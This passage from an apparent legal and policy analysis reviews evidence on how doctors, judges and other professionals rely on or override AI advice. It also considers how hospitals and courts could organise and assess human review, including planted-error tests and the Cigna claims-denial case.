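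Fok and Weld's account also fits several newer results. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps showed clinicians what the model had looked at, but not whether the patient had pneumonia. Kim and colleagues' sources let people check an answer directly. The newer LSAT result fits less well, because Fok and Weld listed the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment as not allowing verification. Either the newer explanations were easier to check, or something other than verification helped.

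Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, also found a benefit. They asked 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and those who saw explanations did better. This result may support the theory, because people without medical training can often check a written report for a word such as "fracture", though they would find it harder to check the scan itself.

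People do not always verify an AI's advice, even when doing so is easy. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could have compared a short list of ingredients with a photograph, but most did not. Explanations can also be useful when they do not help people verify anything. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who first received an explanation of an AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability. They then delegated more tasks to the AI and chose more effectively which ones to delegate. This result does not contradict Fok and Weld's theory, which covers only decisions in which the AI gives advice and the person decides.

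The theory suggests that highlights on head scans should help a radiologist catch some of the system's false flags, but not the bleeds it misses. If the system flags a bleed and marks a bright spot, she can look at the spot and may recognise it as harmless calcium. That could help her dismiss some of the 95 false flags. But a harmless spot does not prove that the rest of the scan is clear, just as a path that crosses a wall in the maze does not prove that there is no other path. An unflagged scan may have no highlight to check, so she can find the missed bleeds only by reading the scans herself.

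Herbert is worse off, because no explanation lets him verify that April would be good at the job. He can check whether the system recorded her degree correctly, but her performance would also depend on events that neither he nor the system can foresee.

This kind of uncertainty also affects how a court should use reliance measures. Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate merely because the advice turned out to be wrong. Suppose a loan officer receives two identical applications and the same favourable advice on both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, she was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, even though she had the same information both times. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she could expect the AI to do better than she would, given what she knew.

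Their standard is closer to that of negligence law, which also depends on what was reasonable at the time. A radiologist who followed wrong advice has over-relied on the system in Schemmer and colleagues' sense, but she may not have been careless. If comparable radiologists with the same display resist only 27% of the system's errors, following this one is weak evidence that she was careless. A court could still find that the whole profession should be more careful, as *Bolitho* allows, but it would need a reason other than that the system gave an explanation.

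## How professionals rely on AI advice in practice

How other professionals use similar AI advice partly determines what the law can reasonably expect of a radiologist. Researchers study this through simulations and records of real decisions. In simulations, professionals decide past or invented cases for which the researchers already have an answer, so mistakes are easy to count but have no real consequences. Records of real decisions show how people behave when mistakes matter, but often don't show whether they were right. Most of the medical evidence comes from simulations, and most of the evidence on judges comes from court records.

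### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice about mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

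| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The drops of 37 to 60 percentage points are measured from accuracy with right suggestions, not from accuracy without advice, so they include any help the right suggestions gave.

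*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. The readers were looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Readers | Rated the scan unremarkable without AI | Rated it unremarkable with a false AI finding |
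|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Here the false findings had no visible effect on the very experienced readers. With only thirty readings per group, this could be chance. But the tasks also differ in a way that fits Fok and Weld's account of verification. A mark on an artery shows an expert exactly where to look, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category gives her nothing specific to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm independently.

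### Radiologists who discount good advice

Professionals can also fail to make use of good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest x-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI system's probabilities, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both or neither. Five chest radiology specialists supplied the reference answers.

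The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged by those answers, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. By contrast, access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because two effects cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a middling probability. The harm is odd, because someone who understood the AI's output correctly could give an uncertain prediction little weight and do no worse than without it.

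Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how people combine evidence. Written in odds, it is:

odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (the radiologist's own odds)^*d*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common a given AI output is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. A radiologist who weighs everything correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, where *b* is the weight she gives the AI's evidence and *d* is the weight she gives her own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d*, meaning that she overweights the AI compared with her own reading, and automation neglect when *b* is smaller. The radiologists' behaviour fitted automation neglect, but they also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same x-ray.

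An invented case shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI's output is nine times as common among patients with the disease. She discounts it, with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, so she multiplies her odds by 3 (the square root of 9) and gets 0.75, a probability of 43%. But the AI was responding to the same shadow, and among patients who have such a shadow, its output is only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease. The correct odds are therefore 0.375, a probability of 27%. She gave the AI too little weight but still raised her estimate too much, because she counted the shadow twice. If she orders a further test whenever the probability exceeds one in three, the AI's output leads her to order an unjustified test.

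An explanation might help with this mistake, since a highlighted shadow would show her that the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. The experiment can't settle this because the AI gave only probabilities. Only 16% of participants thought the AI inaccurate, and all participants had looked at 50 example outputs in training, so simple distrust doesn't seem to explain the results. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. But the AI was an academic model published in 2019, so the comparison with radiologists may understate what current systems can do.

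### Advice from language models

In a 2024 randomised trial, physicians similarly gained little from a language model that performed well on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases using conventional resources, and half of them also had a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

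Those trials measured whether access to a model helps, which reveals little about what doctors do when the model is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* addresses that question more directly. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model made less-experienced physicians significantly better at recognising rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the benefit shrank markedly. Having the model reason at greater length did not restore it, which suggests that a model's written reasoning may not expose its mistakes.

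*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. General cardiologists said that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the patient's records. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these, and that cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Others, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report never mentioned, were easy to check against the file. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, so it may be too low.

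### Losing the skill to check

A radiologist who relies on software for years may become worse at reading scans without it and no longer be able to catch its errors. The best-known evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, the rate in those they performed without it was 22.4%.

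This is an observational comparison of two periods, so any change in patients, staffing or workload between them could account for some of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

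| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. The researchers had expected a lasting gain, but nobody became measurably better or worse once the AI was removed.

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change after AI includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Training may also matter. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to have better quality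 measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

If skill loss is real, it could also lower the standard of care. If most of the radiologist's colleagues have become worse at reading scans without AI, a miss that would once have looked careless may now look normal. A court could still reject the new norm under *Bolitho*.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear in court. Records of these judges' actual decisions cover tens of thousands of cases.

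In Virginia, judges began to receive algorithmic risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the judges changed their sentences in response but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to an earlier version of the paper, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but the judges appeared to use the scores less over time. They also treated young defendants leniently, even though young people reoffend more.

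That leniency is not necessarily a mistake. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a second chance. In that case, she has understood the score but is pursuing an aim it does not measure.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) finds that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Individual judges' distrust of such tools does not account for this, so a clearer explanation of each score might not change their behavior.

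The most detailed figures concern bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, the factors behind them, and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. But the recommendations still influenced them, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

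### Outcomes that nobody observes

The bail judges' 18% override rate shows that they did not automatically follow the advice they were given, but not whether their overrides were good decisions. Overrides are hard to evaluate because courts can record whether a released defendant is arrested again or misses a court date, but no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

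Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants. A judge releases 54 of them, and a hypothetical 20 of those 54 break the rules. To tell whether she chose well, we would also need to know how many of the 46 she kept in jail would have broken the rules if released.

| Detained defendants who would have broken the rules | Expected violations if she had released 54 at random | Her choices were |
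|---|---|---|
| 37 of 46 | 31 | Better than chance |
| 17 of 46 | 20 | No better than chance |
| 5 of 46 | 14 | Worse than chance |

The court records are the same in all three rows. A newspaper that reported her 20 violations as proof of poor judgement could be completely wrong, and so could a defender who pointed to the 34 people who caused no trouble.

Angelova and colleagues solved the problem using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore receives similar defendants on average, so lenient judges' cases show what happens when the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detain are released. Suppose, using invented figures, that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see violations by 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see violations by 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody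 gives an estimated violation rate of 16% for *all* defendants with low scores. The researchers repeated this for different scores to estimate how many violations would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with each judge's overall release rate unchanged.

The judges' decisions increased violations by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for violence while on release.

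These estimates assume that the line continues as expected beyond the most lenient judges and that preventing violations is the judges' only legitimate aim. The second assumption suits bail in this city, where the law allows no other aim, but it would not suit sentencing. Without the random assignment, the same records would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. This wide range is a reason for caution about any claim that a hospital's or bank's overrides were good or bad.

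Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, randomised whether a judge in Wisconsin received a risk score. Their preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. A randomised trial can measure the score's effect without bias, but it cannot show what any particular detained person would have done if released.

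Medicine has the same problem in a milder form. Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of specialists partly because doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose x-rays raise concern. If a radiologist wrongly clears a head scan, doctors find the bleed only if the patient gets worse or has another scan. Employers and lenders are closer to the judges' position, since they never learn how April would have done the job or whether OQ would have repaid a loan.

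### Fear of the visible mistake

Only some mistakes come to light, so reviewers have more reason to avoid those. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone dangerous but rarely finds out about detaining someone harmless.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright interprets this as evidence that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes, because a judge who released a defendant could point to the official advice if the defendant reoffended.

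The judges' actual behaviour matches the incentive in Wei and colleagues' model, which uses hypothetical figures. In the model, a doctor agrees with the Oracle because part of the blame will then fall on it. But the recommendation protected the judges without being explained any better, so the effect is better evidence of the influence of official backing than of understanding.

Elections have a similar influence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and violations hardly changed. Closer scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more but did not noticeably improve their decisions.

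### Public services

One of the more encouraging field studies concerns call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. The screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

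Because of the fault, the researchers could identify wrong scores by recalculating them, without knowing what later happened to each child. But a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the study doesn't show whether the screeners would notice when that happens. The screeners could also compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas a radiologist looking at a single scan may not have comparable information.

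*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports two experiments with 605 and 904 Dutch participants. In both, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants also followed advice more readily when it confirmed a stereotype (selective adherence), whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

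A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold once officials forget the scandal.

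### Hiring and lending

Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li's 2018 study of real hiring data, in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires overall.

Those data concern the quality of the people hired, not whether a human reviewer prevents discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied that question in a large simulation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, participants chose which one should get a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another received advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received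 advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also used LIME to break down each recommendation, so a participant might see two pluses next to "male" for one applicant and two minuses next to "female" for the other. Participants were still just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues reported a rate of 55% for both in a conference abstract. This rate need not mean that the advice had much influence, because someone choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the advice about half the time.

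Baum and colleagues expected an explanation to give Herbert grounds to doubt the advice, even if he had to work out what April's college and postcode implied. These professionals saw gender listed openly and did not become more sceptical. Some features of the experiment could explain this. Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the data used to build them (about 91% compared with 85%). The applicants also stood to lose only a few euros. Because every recommendation came with an explanation, the experiment cannot show what participants would have done without one.

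The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could override the system's advice to choose them. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

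### What a court can presume about the reviewer

The learned intermediary doctrine and the Commission's abandoned liability proposal both assume that a person with the final say exercised independent judgement. The evidence does not support presuming this in general. It also does not support presuming that people defer to AI, since Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool and Allegheny's screeners resisted faulty scores.

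The direction of the error depends on the people and the setting. Inexperienced doctors are the most easily misled, but they also gain the most from good advice. People seem better at resisting a wrong output when they can compare it with separate information. They respond to blame and elections, though small payments for accuracy did not change how radiologists used AI. People more easily accept advice that matches what they already believe. Workload probably matters too, but none of these studies varied it on its own. The bail judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

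A court could sometimes use an estimate instead of the presumption. For readers in the aneurysm study who saw a false AI finding, the estimate could be based on how often they rated the scan as anything other than unremarkable.

| Readers | Suspicious ratings without AI | Suspicious ratings with a false AI finding | Minimum share due to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 12 of 23 (52%) |
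| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 11 (0%) |

If an inexperienced reader reported an aneurysm after a false alert, it is slightly more likely than not that she would not have reported it without the AI. The data give no reason to think the AI changed a very experienced reader's mind. One small experiment could not decide a lawsuit. These figures also concern false alarms, so the patient with the missed bleed would need equivalent figures for scans the AI did not flag. But the calculation shows what evidence would be relevant, and why the same presumption should not apply to a trainee and a consultant.

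Exercising independent judgement is also different from taking care. Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm made worse decisions by using their own judgement. A radiologist who follows a system with a better record than hers may be acting reasonably, even though she exercises little independent judgement. A hospital's override rate is weak evidence of either independence or care.

Even in a single case, it is difficult to prove that a reviewer was unduly swayed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony appears to be the only workable method for now. The expert also needs to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. With April's application, people disagree about what a fair ranking would be, and it is unclear whether Herbert would have to accept the provider's definition of fairness. An expert could show that managers choose differently after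 seeing the system's ranking, but not that their choice without it was right.

A rebuttable presumption is therefore easier to defend than a fixed one, provided the reviewer can get the evidence to rebut it. The radiologist would need to know how colleagues with her experience read comparable scans with and without the system. She cannot organise that test herself. The hospital and the company could, but both may prefer that the court blame her.

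## Organising the review and keeping a record

The hospital controls most of the evidence about whether its radiologist actually made the decision. It sets her workload, chooses what appears on her screen and decides which data to keep. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, proposes testing oversight by asking whether the person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". A deployer has to arrange at least five things before the person who signs can pass that test.

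### Conditions for a real review

The reviewer must be competent to do the task without the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that AI takes away the practice this competence depends on, and that professionals should regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without autopilot. The evidence that skills decline is mixed, since detection fell among the Polish colonoscopists but not the Norwegian ones. A hospital could still reserve one day a fortnight for reading scans without software. If radiologists begin to find fewer bleeds on those days, the hospital should suspect that they can no longer check the system properly.

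Competence also includes knowing how the system fails. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that hospitals should train doctors on simulated AI errors and be liable if they do not.

The reviewer also needs enough time. Reading 200 scans in an eight-hour day leaves 144 seconds for each, including the report. Research has not established a minimum time, because the field studies of professionals did not vary workload separately from other factors. The hospital can set a limit by timing careful readings done without AI. If these take four minutes on average, a day's list should contain at most 120 scans. If many readings are still too short for anyone to have scrolled through the whole scan, the limit has failed.

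Information beyond the AI output gives a reviewer something to check it against. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical history reduced radiologists' error, but the AI's probabilities on average did not. Allegheny's call screeners could also compare a faulty risk score with other information. The hospital should therefore display the referral letter and earlier scans next to the alert, and Herbert should have the applications as well as the ranking. The review adds little if access logs show that nobody opens these files, or if the written reasons only repeat the alert.

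A radiologist has authority to overrule the output if she can depart from it without waiting for someone who may refuse. The Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still made them, so an extra step does not necessarily prevent overrides. But if only disagreement requires a written justification, agreeing is always less work. A hospital can avoid this by asking for a short reason whether the radiologist agrees or disagrees. The hospital has a problem if supervisors reverse nearly every override, or if radiologists admit in private that they signed reports they doubted.

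Finally, the hospital must not penalise her for using that authority. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule a system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The bail judges followed more recommendations to detain just before elections, which suggests that fear of blame changes decisions. A hospital can investigate wrong agreements and wrong overrides in the same way, and keep override counts out of appraisals. If overrides drop sharply after the hospital disciplines a colleague for one, staff have probably concluded that agreeing is safer.

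### Who reads first

If the radiologist reads the scan before she sees the output, it cannot influence her first judgement, and the hospital gets a record of that judgement. Htin recommends a similar arrangement for sentencing. The judge enters her reasons before the software shows the risk score, and the system prompts her to reconcile her reasons with the score if they diverge.

Buçinca and colleagues tested displays designed to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including some that made them decide before seeing it. These displays reduced over-reliance, but people also made less use of correct advice. Whether people review a case before or after seeing the AI's output has legal consequences too, because mock jurors have judged a radiologist less harshly when she read the scan both before and after seeing it.

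Reading each scan before seeing the software's output takes longer, and an extra 20 seconds on each of 200 scans would add 67 minutes to the day. Reading first also conflicts with one of the main reasons to buy a bleed detector, which is to move urgent scans to the front of the queue. When a scan jumps ahead of 30 others, the radiologist knows that the software flagged it, even if the screen hides the alert. The hospital could keep the urgent queue but hide the score and the coloured patch until she has entered a first finding. She would then know about the flag but not where the software had marked a possible bleed, so she would still have to search the whole scan.

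### Showing uncertainty and error rates

The screen should also indicate how far to trust the output. It could show, from the hospital's figures, that 68% of flags are false and 0.6% of unflagged scans contain a bleed. Rates for particular types of case are even more useful. If the system misses four of every six bleeds at the base of the skull, the screen could remind the radiologist to examine that area herself.

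A score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 scans scored 0.70 show a bleed. Even then, people can misuse it, as the chest radiologists did when the AI gave a middling probability. Htin wants systems to warn users when a case is unlike the system's training data. Such a warning resembles the note about the unusual apartment, which helped people correct a model's mistake.

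Htin goes further and argues that it is a breach of duty to use a black box for serious decisions without uncertainty estimates and saliency maps (the heat maps discussed earlier). But heat maps did not significantly help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, so a court would have little reason to find a hospital negligent merely for leaving them out.

### Monitoring overrides

A hospital can easily count overrides, but the count is a poor measure of their quality. Suppose two radiologists receive the same 140 flags, of which 45 are true, and each dismisses 95. Their override counts are equal even if one dismissed only the false flags and the other dismissed all 45 true ones.

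| | False flags dismissed | True flags dismissed | Bleeds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90 of 95 | 5 of 45 | 40 |
| Radiologist B | 64 of 95 | 31 of 45 | 14 |

Both have an override rate of 68%, the same as the share of flags that are false. But B did no better than someone choosing 95 flags at random.

The hospital could tell them apart only by finding out what happened to the patients whose flags they dismissed. Because doctors rarely order more tests for those patients, it would have to send a random sample of dismissed flags to a second radiologist. It should also sample scans on which the radiologist and the system agreed, because a bleed that both missed would not show up as a disagreement.

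### Planting errors

A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done something similar for years, with software that adds images of weapons to x-rays of real bags. The hospital could take old scans that the system misread and for which the diagnosis is confirmed, and put them on the worklist under dummy names. The radiologists would know that tests take place but not which scans are tests. After a radiologist reported on a test scan, the screen would show that it was a test, and someone would have to keep dummy results out of real patients' files.

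Suppose the radiologists catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. Another 50 would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the hospital should report a range. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate one for a proportion, uses this formula:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.738 ± 0.133) ÷ 1.077, or about 56% to 81%.

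| Errors caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

The first row shows why a hospital should not judge one radiologist on ten tests. The formula also requires the 50 results to be independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger if a single careless reader handled 20 of them. The hospital must also count how often its radiologists overrule correct outputs, because a reviewer who overruled every output would catch every planted error.

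An explainability score cannot replace this test, because a patch's faithfulness score would be the same if nobody looked at the scan. The planted errors measure how often these radiologists, with this display and workload, stop a mistake. Since the whole interval is above 50%, a typical reader would more likely than not have caught an error like the planted ones. In a lawsuit, the hospital could use this to show that its review works, and the patient could use it to argue that her radiologist fell below the usual standard. If the readers had caught only 27%, the figure would support the radiologist's defence and count as evidence against the hospital's review.

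The result does not show that explanations helped. To test that, the hospital would have to display them for a random half of the errors. If readers caught 20 of 25 errors with explanations and 15 of 25 without, the difference would be 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +45 points. The hospital would need about 80 errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A hospital can also plant only the kinds of error it knows about, and its staff may be more alert while tests are frequent.

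Planted errors would also make it easier to apply Htin's main legal argument, which relies on the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law. Under that formula, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 head scans a year and the system misses 100 bleeds. If reading first raises the share of these that radiologists catch from 70% to 80%, ten fewer missed bleeds will reach patients. If one in ten causes an injury worth £800,000, the expected saving is £800,000 a year. Twenty extra seconds per scan would take 111 hours a year and cost about £11,000 at £100 an hour. Htin says that a breach would then be "mathematically evident". That is true only if the ten-point improvement is real, and measuring it requires a test with planted errors.

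### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, is the best-known example of a company accused of using doctors' signatures without a real review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica, describes a process called PxDx. Software checked whether the codes for a patient's procedure and diagnosis were on Cigna's list of accepted pairs. If they were not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it together with many others. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

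At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. A doctor who looked at a batch of 50 claims for one minute and then signed them without opening a file would have the same average. Cigna disputes the criticism and says the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures that patients have already had.

The case shows a limit of explainability, even with simple software. "This test is not on the list for this diagnosis" is a clear and presumably faithful explanation, but a doctor who did not open the patient's file could not tell from it whether the test was justified anyway.

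In July 2023, patients sued Cigna, alleging that it rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). On 30 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the patients had not alleged enough facts, but let them amend their complaint. After Cigna submitted an affidavit from one of its own doctors, he also held that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that the PxDx software had denied their treatment. A patient cannot tell from a refusal letter whether software selected her claim, so she depends on the insurer's records even to establish that she has a case.

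No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties say Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They propose that the two remaining named plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 for permission to represent a wider class, and that the last brief on that question be due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing depositions.

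### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) would say that improving how people sign off on decisions is still the wrong remedy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that require people to supervise algorithms in public decisions. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, others require that officials keep discretion, and the strictest require meaningful oversight, for example by officials who understand the system and can override it.

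His first objection is that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and introduce biases of their own, and explanations have not reliably changed this. His second objection is that the policies let an agency adopt a system that would be unacceptable on its own, because a person nominally checks each decision. The agency and the vendor benefit from the algorithm, while the official who does the checking takes the blame for its faults. On this view, an oversight rule may be worse than no rule because it makes a flawed system look safe.

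Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works in practice. The public would then have to be able to review that justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the system. For example, an agency that proposes to have caseworkers check every benefit decision would have to show, perhaps with planted errors, that they catch the system's mistakes.

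One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. The Allegheny screeners resisted faulty scores, and the most experienced readers of brain scans were not misled by false AI findings. These are exceptions among many discouraging results, but they suggest some reviews deserve to count. Green's scheme could accommodate such reviews, since it would allow oversight that an agency has shown to work.

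Another reply to Green is that a person can do other jobs besides catching errors. Htin draws on a taxonomy by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that includes slowing a decision down and acting as a fail-safe in unusual cases. A person may also be needed to hear someone's objections. This answers Green only if the rule states which job the person has and the deployer gives her the means to do it. Cockburn makes a complaint close to Green's, that companies use human involvement to "launder accountability".

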